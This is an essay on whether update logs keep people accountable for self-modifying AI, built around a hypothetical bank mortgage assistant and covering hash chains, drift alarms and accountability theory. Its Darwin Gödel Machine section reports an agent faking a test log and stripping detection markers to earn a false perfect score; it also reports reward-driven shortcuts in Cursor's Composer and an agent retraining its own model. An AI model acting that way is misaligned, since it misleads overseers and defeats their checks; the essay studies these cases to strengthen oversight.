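# Do Records of a Self-Modifying AI's Updates Keep Humans Accountable for It?

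## Self-modifying AI, update records and what accountability requires

A self-modifying AI is a system whose own outputs or experience cause lasting changes to its weights, memory or code. Most AI models change only when their developer releases a new version. A self-modifying system keeps changing after release, sometimes daily, and changes may take effect before the people who run it have looked at them. One proposal for controlling such systems is an update provenance record, a time-ordered log of every lasting change, with the data behind it, the tests it passed and the person or program that approved it. People disagree about whether such a log keeps anyone accountable for what the system then does, or only documents changes that nobody understood or controlled.

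In a hypothetical case, a bank runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about mortgages. Every night the assistant writes training examples from the day's conversations, and a scheduled job uses them to update a small set of added weights. The bank logs each update. One morning, after months without problems, the assistant begins advising customers with irregular incomes to take interest-only loans that they cannot afford, and several apply before anyone at the bank notices. The bank can tell from the log which conversations went into the previous night's update and when the new version went live. But it may not know why those conversations led to bad advice, and no employee chose the change.

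*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. In that case, the bank's staff fine-tune the model on data that a risk committee has approved. Here the model writes the training data and a timer starts the training, so the staff and committee are not involved in each update, though they are still involved in the decision to start the process.

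### How a model can train itself

A language model is a large network of simple units, and its weights are the numbers that determine how strongly each unit influences the others. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, and it need not change the original weights. A popular technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves them as they are and trains a thin layer of new weights on top, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* likens to putting a sticky note in a cookbook. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. The bank's "small set of added weights" is a layer of this kind. Such a layer takes up about as much storage as a short phone video, so the bank could keep a copy from every night.

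In a self-generated update, the model writes the training examples that a person would pick in ordinary fine-tuning. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, called SEAL, built at MIT. Its main experiment uses short passages of text, each with a set of questions about its content.

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. The researchers call this text a self-edit.
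2. A training program fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, using LoRA. If θ stands for the weights before and SE for the self-edit, the new weights are θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where SFT means supervised fine-tuning.
3. The updated model answers the questions without seeing the passage, so it can rely only on what the update put into its weights.
4. The program tries five self-edits per passage in this way and rewards the one that raises the score most.
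5. The program then trains the model on the winning self-edits, which makes it likelier to write similar ones in future, and the cycle starts again with the improved model.

The inner loop (steps 1 to 3) changes what the model knows, while the outer loop changes how the model writes its own lessons. Only the outer loop needs the reward. A bank that copied the design would probably run the outer loop before release and the inner loop every night afterward.

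Before any update, a model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the bare passages raised that only to 33.5%. Fine-tuning on statements that the model wrote without any reward training brought it to 39.7%, and two rounds of the outer loop brought it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with statements written by GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model. When the researchers trained the model on 200 passages at once, SEAL still scored highest, at 43.8%.

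In a smaller experiment by the same team, which used visual puzzles, the self-edit consisted of training choices rather than facts. The model chose how to transform the example puzzles into extra training data, and it chose settings such as the learning rate, which governs how large each adjustment to the weights is. After reward training, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The team used only a few puzzles and picked ones that the model could solve under good settings. Even so, a model that chooses its own learning rate decides how much an update changes it as well as what the update teaches.

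Two limits of SEAL matter for the bank. First, the program could tell a good self-edit from a bad one because every passage came with questions and reference answers, but a day of mortgage conversations has no reference answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions, in which case the bank's assistant would produce both its training material and the test of what it learned. Second, when the researchers applied one self-edit after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell, though it did not collapse. A night of training on questions about remortgaging could similarly weaken something the assistant had learned about affordability, even though nothing in that night's data mentioned affordability.

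More recent work changes a model's weights without training. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, its graded answers to mathematics practice problems and a limited number of test runs, and blocked every standard training tool. The model wrote code that altered its weights directly. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. In five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems, it withdrew its edit and kept its original weights. Smaller models in the same family made no edit or made edits that ruined them. This is a laboratory result, but it complicates the idea of a record that lists "the data used", because an edit of this kind comes from a session of diagnosis and code rather than a training set.

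### What changes, and how much of it a person can read

An AI system can change more than its own weights. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) surveys systems that revise their memory, their stored skills or the program around the model, and some that revise how they improve themselves. Wen judges that existing studies show systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them, but that the studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

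For accountability, the main difference between these targets is how much a person can learn by looking at them. Code and standing instructions are text, so a reviewer can compare yesterday's file with today's, see the changed lines and restore the old ones, though the effects of a change may still be hard to see in a long program. Memory is harder to review. If the bank's assistant kept notes on past customers, a reviewer could read each note without knowing how much it would affect the next conversation. With weights, the reviewer sees a long list of numbers that differ slightly from the previous list. A reader can't interpret these numbers, and the practical way to find out what they do is to run the model and watch.

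*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) rates how observable the parts of an agent are on a scale that ends at 1. An agent's written description of itself scores 1.00, its memory 0.55 and its weights 0.15. These rough figures are Tallam's own illustrative judgements, not measurements, but their ordering is hard to dispute. Tallam's more important point is that changing the weights alters how the system interprets everything it is told, whereas changing an instruction alters what it is told. Weight changes, the kind the bank's assistant makes, are therefore both the hardest to observe and the most far-reaching.

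### What companies actually run

At the start of 2026, the large chatbots did not learn from their users in this way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a company usually trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it, then leaves the weights unchanged until it has trained and tested a successor. When a chatbot recalls a customer's name, it is looking the name up in stored notes. The same essay criticizes companies for disclosing little about how often they replace one version with the next. In robotics, *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, September 2026) found that developers of humanoid robots still mostly train a control system once and leave it frozen in use.

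By contrast, changes to memory and instructions are already common. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes products that save useful memories and propose revisions to their own instructions, with a person approving the result. The article predicts that many teams will adopt this practice without thinking of it as learning. It describes routine weight updates as a harder step, held back as much by worries about privacy, forgetting and rollback as by missing tools.

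At least one company has nonetheless taken that step. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, describes a cycle that can release a new version of Composer to users as often as every five hours. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from sessions with the current version. It converts users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. In a trial against the existing model, users kept 2.28% more of the edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The pace may have changed since March. Cognition, the company behind the Windsurf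 code editor, also reports that feedback from real users drives its training runs.

Cursor's engineers describe two mistakes they made in training Composer. At one stage they discarded every example in which the model issued an invalid command. Those failures then went unpenalised, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. At another stage, the reward made asking a clarifying question safer for the model than attempting a risky edit, and it began to make fewer edits. The engineers noticed and corrected both problems. Both behaviours were unintended and resulted from how the company scored the data, which a list of the conversations used would not have revealed.

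Composer's weights change because of its own outputs and what users do with them, so it fits the broad definition of a self-modifying system. But Cursor's staff built the loop, chose the reward and set the conditions for release. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish active self-evolution, which the system itself initiates, from passive self-evolution, which outside data and control trigger. Composer is at the passive end. The evidence for active self-evolution comes from laboratories. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, reports a controlled experiment in which a coding agent was asked only to fix an application's wrong answers. The agent retrained the model that powered both the application and the agent itself, then put the retrained model into service.

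The bank's assistant falls somewhere between Composer and Irregular's agent. The bank schedules an update every night, and the model determines what goes into it. This combination remains hypothetical, but it requires no new invention because each part already exists. SEAL supplies the self-written data, commercial LoRA services supply the added weights, and Cursor has shown that a company can retrain several times a day.

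### Accountability and its neighbours

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping. In 1085, William I of England required landholders to count their possessions, and royal agents recorded the results in the Domesday Books. In modern politics, authorities now owe the account to citizens. Bovens complains that the term has come to cover all sorts of good intentions. His own definition, published in 2007 for the study of European institutions, is deliberately narrow. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

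For Bovens, the forum must be a specific person or body, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a superior. The actor must be under an obligation, which can be informal, and cannot simply choose what to disclose. The consequences may be a fine, a lost job or a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave the penalty to others. But consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. For the same reason, Bovens says that transparency is not the same as accountability. Open files help a forum, but they do not guarantee that any forum will examine them.

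In the mortgage case the natural actor is the bank, or a named manager within it, and the forum might be a financial regulator, a court or the bank's own risk committee. The assistant is a poor candidate for the actor because, although it can generate a fluent justification on request, a fine or dismissal would not punish it. Even a perfect log would make the bank transparent at most, not accountable, if no outsider had the right to question the log.

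The word "accountability" is also used for several other ideas, which the case helps to distinguish. Suppose investigators restore the previous day's version and the bad advice stops. They have then established that the overnight update caused the bad advice, but they have not yet identified a person who is answerable for it.

Answerability is the duty to give reasons for an outcome, whether or not one is to blame for it. A head of mortgage lending who joined the bank last week may have to explain the episode to the regulator even though they did nothing wrong. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats answerability as the first step in the accountability relation, followed by questioning and consequences.

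Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it does not always depend on fault. Many legal systems make manufacturers pay for the damage their defective products cause, even if they took every reasonable care. Under a similar rule, a bank could owe its customers money even if no individual there behaved badly.

Blame has stricter requirements. To blame people is to hold that they did wrong and deserve criticism for it. Philosophers have traditionally set two conditions for blame, which they often trace to Aristotle's discussion of ignorance and compulsion in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or ought to have known, what they were doing and what was likely to result. The control condition is that the person had real power over whether it happened.

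The nightly update makes both conditions hard to meet. The engineer who launched the process in spring had control over it, and could have added a test or a human check, but did not know how the update on a particular autumn night would change the advice. The compliance officer who opens the log the next morning can learn that something changed, but only after the chance to stop it has passed. If nobody meets both conditions, the harm falls into what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Whether there is a gap depends largely on how we interpret "ought to have known", since an engineer who starts a process knowing that its results will be unpredictable may be at fault for starting it, whatever any single update does.

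Under Bovens's definition, a log can supply the information that an account needs, but not the forum or the threat of consequences. People disagree about whether it allows anyone to explain and justify what happened. Ojewale and colleagues hold that a complete and tamper-evident record does support accountability, because a forum can use it to trace what a system did back to particular versions and approvals, and from there to the people who must defend them. Sceptics reply that when nobody could predict, explain or stop an update, a record of it gives people neither understanding nor control, and the name beside "approved" is a formality. Others hold that whoever releases a self-modifying system and keeps it running must answer for its behaviour, whether or not they understood any of its updates. On this view, the record is evidence of how well they met that duty but does not create it.

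## The case that update records keep people accountable

When an AI system gives harmful advice, the organisation that runs it often cannot establish which version was live, what data had shaped it or who approved its release. Ojewale and colleagues start from this problem. The facts usually exist, but they are scattered across engineers' experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, and are hard to put in order afterwards. Published documentation such as a model card describes a model only at release. Tools for tracking training runs record data and settings well but often omit who approved a change and why. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that puts the technical history and the human decisions into one log. The design does not require a person to start the training, so it can also cover automatic nightly updates.

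### What goes into the log

Engineers attach small programs called emitters to the tools they already use, and these programs write most of the entries. During training, the emitters record when each run starts and ends, the test results and every saved version of the model. At release, they record when a version went live, for which users, and with what instructions and settings. After release, they record signs of trouble, such as a triggered safety filter, a shift in behaviour or an incident report.

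People write the other entries, which are approvals, risk waivers and attestations. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or a wider release. A risk waiver permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation states that something is true, for instance that testing was complete. Each of these entries names the person who made the decision and gives their reasons, the versions covered, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

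Every entry, whoever or whatever wrote it, has the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the actor, the type of event, and the identifiers of the model, dataset and deployment concerned. It also has a space for details and two digital fingerprints that tie it to the previous entry. An auditor can use the shared identifiers to find every entry about one model between two dates.

Keeping approvals and waivers in the same log as the technical events, rather than in separate committee minutes, lets an auditor check one against the other. The auditor can see whether a release came before its approval, or whether a pilot approved for a few hundred customers grew into a release to everyone. The log also dates the reasons for each decision, so nobody can improve them once the outcome is known. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a stricter version of the log for high-risk uses could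 require a matching approval before any release. Because software can read the log, a bank could build that rule into its release software, which would then block any release without a matching approval.

The team wrote a small open-source program, which shows that such a log is feasible and takes little work to build. An engineer can attach the program to a standard training script with a line or two of code, and risk managers can enter approvals without touching the code. The paper reports no trial in a working organisation, so it offers no evidence about how managers or regulators behave once they have such a log.

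### Why old entries are hard to change

A log is weak evidence against its owner if the owner can rewrite it. The usual protection is a hash chain, which relies on a hash function. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

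Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, applies the idea to a model that updates its own weights. The fingerprint for update number t is

h_t = Hash(W_t, h_{t−1}, Hash(B_t))

where W_t stands for the model's weights after the update, B_t for the batch of data behind it, and h_{t−1} for the fingerprint of the previous entry. The program joins these ingredients end to end and takes the fingerprint of the result. The chain begins with h_0 = Hash(W_0), the fingerprint of the weights that the validators originally checked.

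Suppose someone at the bank replaces the data recorded for update 3 with more innocent-looking data. The new B_3 has a different fingerprint, so h_3 changes. Because h_4 is computed from h_3, it changes too, as does every later fingerprint in the chain. The person can recompute them all and produce a chain that looks consistent, but its last fingerprint will no longer match the one that an outside validator wrote down before the alteration. When Nagaraj added just 0.01 to the weights recorded for the third update in a chain of ten, all eight fingerprints from the third to the tenth changed.

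The validator therefore needs to keep only the latest fingerprint to detect tampering anywhere in the history before it. Someone outside the bank must keep that fingerprint, because a bank with the only copy could alter the records and rebuild the chain. Ojewale and colleagues suggest lodging fingerprints with an external timestamping service for this reason. A hash chain also protects only what someone entered, and the second half of Nagaraj's paper discusses owners who enter false information or nothing.

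### How much did the model change?

A fingerprint shows that the weights changed but not how much, because a trivial edit scrambles it as thoroughly as a drastic one. A bank's validators need to know the size of the change. Nagaraj points out that the model-risk guidance banks follow is based on the assumption that the model in use is the one validators checked. A model that is updated nightly no longer meets that assumption after its first update.

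Two updates that move a model's weights equally far can differ in importance. Nagaraj tested this on a classifier with 24 weights by making two changes of exactly equal size, one in the direction in which the model's error rises fastest and the other at right angles to it. The first altered the model's outputs about 2.3 times as much as the second, with ratios between 2.28 and 2.39 over the four sizes tested. Nagaraj warns that the ratio depends on the set-up, and we can infer little from 24 weights about the ratio in a model with billions. (Nagaraj later refers to an order of magnitude, which this study doesn't support.) The small experiment still supports the qualitative point, because one clear counterexample is enough to disprove that equal movements are always equally important.

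The better measure is behavioural drift, the change in a model's outputs on a fixed set of test inputs. The bank and its validators agree on a list of test questions before the first release and put the same questions to every new version. For each question, they compare the probabilities that the old and new versions give to the possible answers. Nagaraj uses a standard quantity from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

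d_t = Σ_i Σ_y p_{t−1}(y | x_i) · log [ p_{t−1}(y | x_i) / p_t(y | x_i) ]

Here x_i is a test question, y is a possible answer, and p_{t−1} and p_t are the probabilities that the old and new versions give to that answer. d_t is zero if the two versions behave identically and positive otherwise.

As an example, take one test question about a self-employed customer, with two possible recommendations. On Monday the assistant recommends an ordinary repayment mortgage with probability 0.9 and an interest-only loan with probability 0.1. On Tuesday the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence for this question is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 with natural logarithms. (An assistant that writes free text has no short list of answers, so the bank would have to use multiple-choice questions or compare the probabilities word by word.)

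Nagaraj adds up the figures for all the test questions. A bank with a long list might prefer the average, which is easier to compare if the list changes length, but an average can hide a shift in a single question. If the list has 100 questions and only this one shifts, the average is about 0.002, which is easy to overlook. Nagaraj recommends including extra questions about consequential decisions, which for a mortgage assistant would mean many questions about customers with irregular incomes. A drift score also measures only the amount of change, so an assistant that suddenly became much better at judging affordability would score as highly as one that became much worse.

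### A running alarm

A bank that looked at each night's drift separately might dismiss a series of moderate changes that together amount to a large one. Nagaraj's alarm keeps a running total instead:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + d_t − k)

The constant k is the drift that the bank considers normal for one update. Each night the program adds the new drift to a running total and subtracts k. If the result is negative, the program sets the total to zero, so that nights with low drift cannot offset a later night with high drift. An alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. Statisticians call this a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. The following figures assume that k is 0.02, the threshold is 0.05 and the total starts at zero.

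| Update | Drift d_t | C_{t−1} + d_t − k | Running total C_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 (alarm) |

Starting from zero, a single update would need a drift of at least 0.07 to set off this alarm. None of the four comes close, and the largest change happened the night before the alarm.

Nagaraj proposes two thresholds. At the lower one, the new version spends 24 hours in shadow testing, which normally means running alongside the live version without customers seeing its answers. At the higher one, a person has to sign off the update. The bank can set the thresholds by deciding how many false alarms it will tolerate, for instance one in 250 working days. In a simulation with the 24-weight classifier, the alarm never went off in 150 honest runs of 5,000 updates each. When Nagaraj introduced a steady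 hidden drift, the alarm caught the smallest drift after seven updates and the largest immediately. These results confirm that the arithmetic works as intended, but they don't show what the false-alarm rate would be for a language model whose customers ask about different things in January and in June.

The formula can miss small changes that add up. If the assistant drifts by 0.019 every night, the running total never rises above zero, although after a year the assistant may be very different from the one the bank approved. Comparing each new version with the approved original, as well as with the previous night's version, would catch this.

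Nagaraj says the scheme can treat a set of added weights, like the bank's, as the whole of W_t, so the bank only has to fingerprint those weights.

### The bank's log for the night in question

Suppose the bank from the mortgage example adopted both designs in April, and the four updates in the table above were made on the nights leading up to the bad advice. The bank's log might then read as follows.

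| When | Entry | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April, 10:05 | Approval | The model risk committee authorises nightly updates for mortgage questions, on condition that an alarm halts release until someone has reviewed the update. |
| 2 September, 16:40 | Risk waiver | The head of digital channels allows updates to go live during an alarm, for 90 days. Reason: two false alarms in August delayed releases. |
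| 15 October, 01:00 | Dataset registered | 412 training examples, which version 183 wrote from 1,356 customer conversations on 14 October. Fingerprint of the file. |
| 01:10 | Fine-tuning started | The scheduler begins a run from version 183. Code version, learning rate and random seed. |
| 01:42 | Version saved | Version 184, with its fingerprint h_184. |
| 01:50 | Evaluation | 193 correct answers to 200 questions on the bank's products. Pass mark: 190. |
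| 01:55 | Drift detected | Drift 0.04, running total 0.06, threshold 0.05. The system emails the model risk team. |
| 02:00 | Deployment completed | The scheduler releases version 184 to all web and mobile customers, under the April approval and the September waiver. |
| 15:20 | Incident opened | A branch loan officer reports several customers with irregular incomes who have applied for interest-only loans. |

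An investigator can use this log, and the files to which it refers, to answer a good many questions.

- Which version advised a particular customer? Version 184, if the conversation took place after 02:00 on 15 October.
- What went into it? The investigator can read the 412 examples and the conversations behind them, and can check from the fingerprint that nobody has replaced the file.
- Was anything else different that day? The log has no entry for a change in the assistant's instructions or its product catalogue, so the new weights are the likeliest cause.
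- What did the bank test? Product knowledge. If none of the 200 questions concerned affordability for people with irregular incomes, the investigator can see that too.
- Did the bank have any warning? Yes, five minutes before the release.
- Who allowed the release to go ahead anyway? The head of digital channels, in September, for a stated reason.
- Who else may have had bad advice? Everyone who asked about mortgages after 02:00, and the bank can now contact them.

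The bank still would not know why those 412 examples produced that advice, and Ojewale and colleagues concede the same about their own mortgage case. No employee chose what changed in version 184, but an employee did choose to let updates go out during an alarm, against a condition the committee had set, because alarms were causing delays. The investigator can question that employee about that decision without knowing why the examples had the effect they did.

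The example admittedly makes the log seem more useful than it otherwise might, because it includes a waiver that looks bad in hindsight. If the drift had stayed under the threshold and the tests had gone smoothly, the log would lead back to the committee that approved nightly updates in April and to whoever wrote the tests. Whether it is fair to hold those people accountable for an update made one night in October depends on a broader argument about what it means to govern a machine.

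### Kroll's argument: someone judged the system fit for its purpose

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll makes that argument most fully in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018). He calls it a category error to say that nobody can understand a computer system because nobody can follow its internal workings. People build or buy a system for a purpose, and before using it they decide that it is good enough for that purpose. They must have had some grounds for that decision, and others can inspect those grounds even if they cannot inspect the mechanism.

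Kroll describes two ways of understanding a system. One is through its design, which includes what its makers wanted it to do, what alternatives they considered, and why they rejected them. The other is through its inputs, outputs and effects in the world, which outsiders can measure without seeing the design. Kroll is wary of asking for explanations of single outputs, because they can turn into just-so stories and people tend to believe a plausible explanation from a machine even when the output is wrong. Kroll would rather have the operators state their assumptions and show how they tested them.

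For the bank, this shifts the inquiry from the 412 examples to the people who decided how the assistant would be updated and tested. Why did the bank choose nightly updates over weekly ones with a human check? Why did the committee think 200 questions about products were an adequate test for an assistant that also estimates what people can afford? The people who made those decisions should be able to answer these questions, and nobody needs to interpret the model's weights to ask them.

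Kroll rejects the excuse that nobody could have foreseen what a system would do, which is the obvious defence for version 184. Doctors can't foresee how every patient will respond to a treatment either, yet their profession holds them to a standard of care and punishes them for falling below it. Operators can review, limit and watch a system even when they can't predict its behaviour in detail. Those who deploy one without adequate grounds for trusting it have, in Kroll's word, committed malpractice. If the committee had good evidence in April that nightly updates were safe, it can present that evidence, and if it had none, it must answer for that.

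In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll argues that traceability requires more than a record of how a system was built and operated. It must also connect those facts to the system's purpose and to the human decisions behind it, in a way that explains why the system behaves as it does. A bare list of fingerprints and timestamps doesn't meet this standard. The bank's log goes further because it also includes the approval, the waiver and the reasons recorded beside them. This is the best justification for Ojewale and colleagues' decision to log them together.

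Engineering standards already tend to support this view. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software that AI agents help to write, collects several official definitions. One defines traceability as the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". Under another, from the US standards agency NIST, people should be able to trace a security-relevant action to whoever it was done for. The paper cautions that nothing in the records it examined determines whether a stated reason is good. A forum in Bovens's sense has to judge that. Kroll agrees, and observes that systems can stay opaque even when the data for judging them exist, because the responsible authorities do nothing with the data.

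Kroll argues that any computer system, even one that uses randomness, can be built so that someone can reproduce what it did, and that failing to do so where it matters is also malpractice. The bank's auditor should therefore be able to take version 183, the 412 examples, the code and the random seed, run the update again and obtain version 184. A match would confirm that the log describes what happened. However, training on graphics processors often gives very slightly different weights each time unless engineers force the calculations into a fixed order. Any difference in the weights changes the fingerprint, so without a fixed order an honest rerun could look like a forgery. The auditor could then compare how the original and reproduced version 184 behave on the test questions.

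Kroll wrote in 2018 about software whose behaviour its makers more or less settle in advance. In a self-modifying system, the purpose and requirements stay the same while the system changes every night. The committee approved a process in April, and that judgement remains reasonable only if someone keeps checking what the process produces. Kroll's position therefore depends on the evaluation and drift entries, which are the only evidence that the April judgement still held in October. These entries work where somebody thought to write down a requirement. A rule against recommending loans that customers can't afford is an obvious requirement, and a regulator would have little sympathy for a bank that didn't test for it, but a charge of malpractice is harder to sustain when the failure is more unusual.

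### Following decisions from one organisation to another

In practice, the bank would probably rent the underlying model from one company, get interest rates from another and run everything on a third company's servers. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018), written by computer scientists and a lawyer at Cambridge, deals with systems that span several companies in this way. A faulty reading in one place can set off a chain of automated decisions in several others, and by the time someone is harmed, it may be unclear which companies were involved.

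The provenance of a piece of data is the history of where it came from, who handled it and what they did to it. Scientists keep such histories so that others can repeat their work. Singh and colleagues want to record decisions in the same way, including everything that fed into a decision and everything that followed from it, across all the organisations involved. They compare this to tracking goods through a supply chain, where a factory can answer to a manufacturer, and the manufacturer to regulators and customers, because each knows where the parts came from.

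They see several uses for such records after something has gone wrong. An investigator can find out which component caused the harm, and so which company may be liable. A company that acted properly can also prove it. If the supplier of interest rates sent correct figures all day on 15 October, it can use its records to show this, and the bank can't blame it. The records also save effort, because investigators can use them to find the component at fault and examine it with whatever specialist methods they have, instead of taking apart every model in the chain.

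The records can also be useful before any harm occurs. A program could compare the source of incoming data with the data a model was trained on and stop the update if they differ too much. In the bank's case, a rule might stop an update if an unusual share of the day's conversations came from one group of customers. A contract could require a supplier to keep and share such records, so that the bank could check whether the supplier was following the terms and enforce them if it wasn't.

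Companies may resist keeping these records because they could expose trade secrets or personal data, or become evidence against the company. Ojewale and colleagues offer a partial solution in which a company publishes a signed reference to an entry in its private log, with a fingerprint of the entry and a few harmless details such as a version number. The supplier of the bank's underlying model could then commit itself to a statement that it made no changes in October, without revealing how it trains its models. If a court later demanded the full entry, it could use the fingerprint to check whether the supplier had altered it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that no shared system of this kind existed when they wrote, and that companies with competing interests would have to agree on formats and rules. Their argument shows what complete records would make possible, but it is a weaker guide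 to what any particular bank could obtain from its suppliers.

### Expecting to answer

All these benefits come after the event or depend on automatic checks. Defenders of records also hope that the prospect of an inquiry will change how people behave. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about automation in computer security, Ghanem (2026) argues that accountability is forward-looking as well as backward-looking, because "the expectation of having to answer" disciplines choices in advance. Someone who knows they will have to justify a release will prepare it differently.

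A log could strengthen this effect without making the punishment heavier, because it makes it much more likely that people who ask questions will find the right person. Without a log, the head of digital channels might have asked an engineer in a corridor to turn off the blocking rule, and six weeks later nobody would have remembered who suggested it. If she has to enter her name, a reason and an expiry date in a file that she cannot later edit undetected, she may decide that two delayed releases don't justify turning the rule off.

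In slides published by the Italian research foundation FUB (2020), Kroll describes accountability as an arrangement in which one party may act freely, subject to its own guess about how the other will judge it. The judging party can look at the facts of the case and needs no general rule set beforehand. This fits self-modifying systems rather well, because no regulator could write rules for every change an assistant might make to itself. A regulator could, however, let banks experiment and tell them that it will examine the records if customers suffer.

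The evidence for deterrence is thin. Ghanem asserts it and cites no experiment. Ojewale and colleagues list whether an audit trail changes behaviour as a question for future field experiments. The claim is plausible because people in many settings are more careful when they expect scrutiny, but they can also make the same decisions and write safer-sounding reasons for them. Deterrence can affect only the choices that people make, which in the bank's log are the approval, the waiver, and the design of the tests and the alarm. It could not affect the scheduler that released version 184 at two in the morning. A bank that wants deterrence to work has to leave some real decisions to people.

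### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best evidence that a record can expose a bad self-modification comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that rewrites its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for almost any interesting program, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested each change instead.

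Their system begins with one coding agent, Python code wrapped around a language model. Only the code changes, while the model's weights stay fixed. In each round, a program selects an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent examines the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The program then tests the resulting agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. On a second set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

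The archive is in effect an update record. It holds a family tree of agents, and a researcher can compare any agent with its parent line by line.

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which developed the system with university researchers, reports that the agent sometimes pretended to use its tools. In one case it wrote a fake log showing that its tests had run and passed, although it had never run them, and it later treated the log as proof that its code worked. The researchers asked the system to fix this problem. They scored it using special markers that helped detect pretended tool use, and they explicitly told it not to remove the markers. Some of its changes did address the problem. Others removed the markers, so the scoring program could no longer detect pretended tool use and gave a perfect score. The team says it caught this because it could trace every change.

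This is a success for the record, because the score was perfect but false, and anyone relying on test results alone would have selected the cheating version. However, the developers are describing their own work, and nobody compared them with researchers who had the final code but no history. A perfect score on a hard problem might have made the developers suspicious even without the history. The history certainly showed them the exact change that removed the markers, and it would also let them find every later agent that inherited it.

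If a system can write convincing false entries, like those in the fake test log, its own account of what it did is weak evidence. Singh and colleagues distinguish between disclosed provenance, which an application reports about itself, and observed provenance, which the surrounding platform captures from outside. Records of a self-modifying system should use observed provenance wherever possible. The bank's training software, rather than its assistant, should register the dataset and report the test results.

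In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not change the program that maintained the archive and chose the parent agents. Researchers have since loosened such limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. As systems become able to edit more of their own machinery, operators have to take more care to keep record-keeping out of their reach.

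### Does the lesson carry over to weights?

The Sakana team relied on a history of the changes and the ability to read them. The bank has a history too. Its log lists every version in order and links each to its parent, and the bank can keep copies of all 184.

That is enough to trace a fault the way programmers do in ordinary software. Suppose the bank discovers the bad advice only in December and doesn't know when it began. It can ask a version from the middle of the series a question about a self-employed customer. If the answer is good, the fault began in a later version; if not, it began in that version or earlier. By halving the range each time, the bank needs at most eight tests to find the first bad version among 184, provided that the fault persisted once it appeared. The bank can then use the log to find the data, the alarm and the people involved, without anyone having to understand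 the weights.

The researchers could read what changed between one agent and the next, and saw that some lines about markers had gone. The bank cannot read the difference between versions 183 and 184 in that way, but it has two partial substitutes. The assistant wrote its training examples in ordinary English, so a person can read what the update was supposed to teach, although the effect of training may not match what the examples appear to teach. The drift test also produces a result for each question, so the bank can look at the questions whose answers changed most.

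These substitutes depend far more on what people already suspect than reading code changes does. A researcher who reads a code change can notice that the markers are missing without having thought to check for them. The drift test can reveal a change in advice to people with irregular incomes only if somebody included such a person in the test questions in April.

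## The case that a record gives neither understanding nor control

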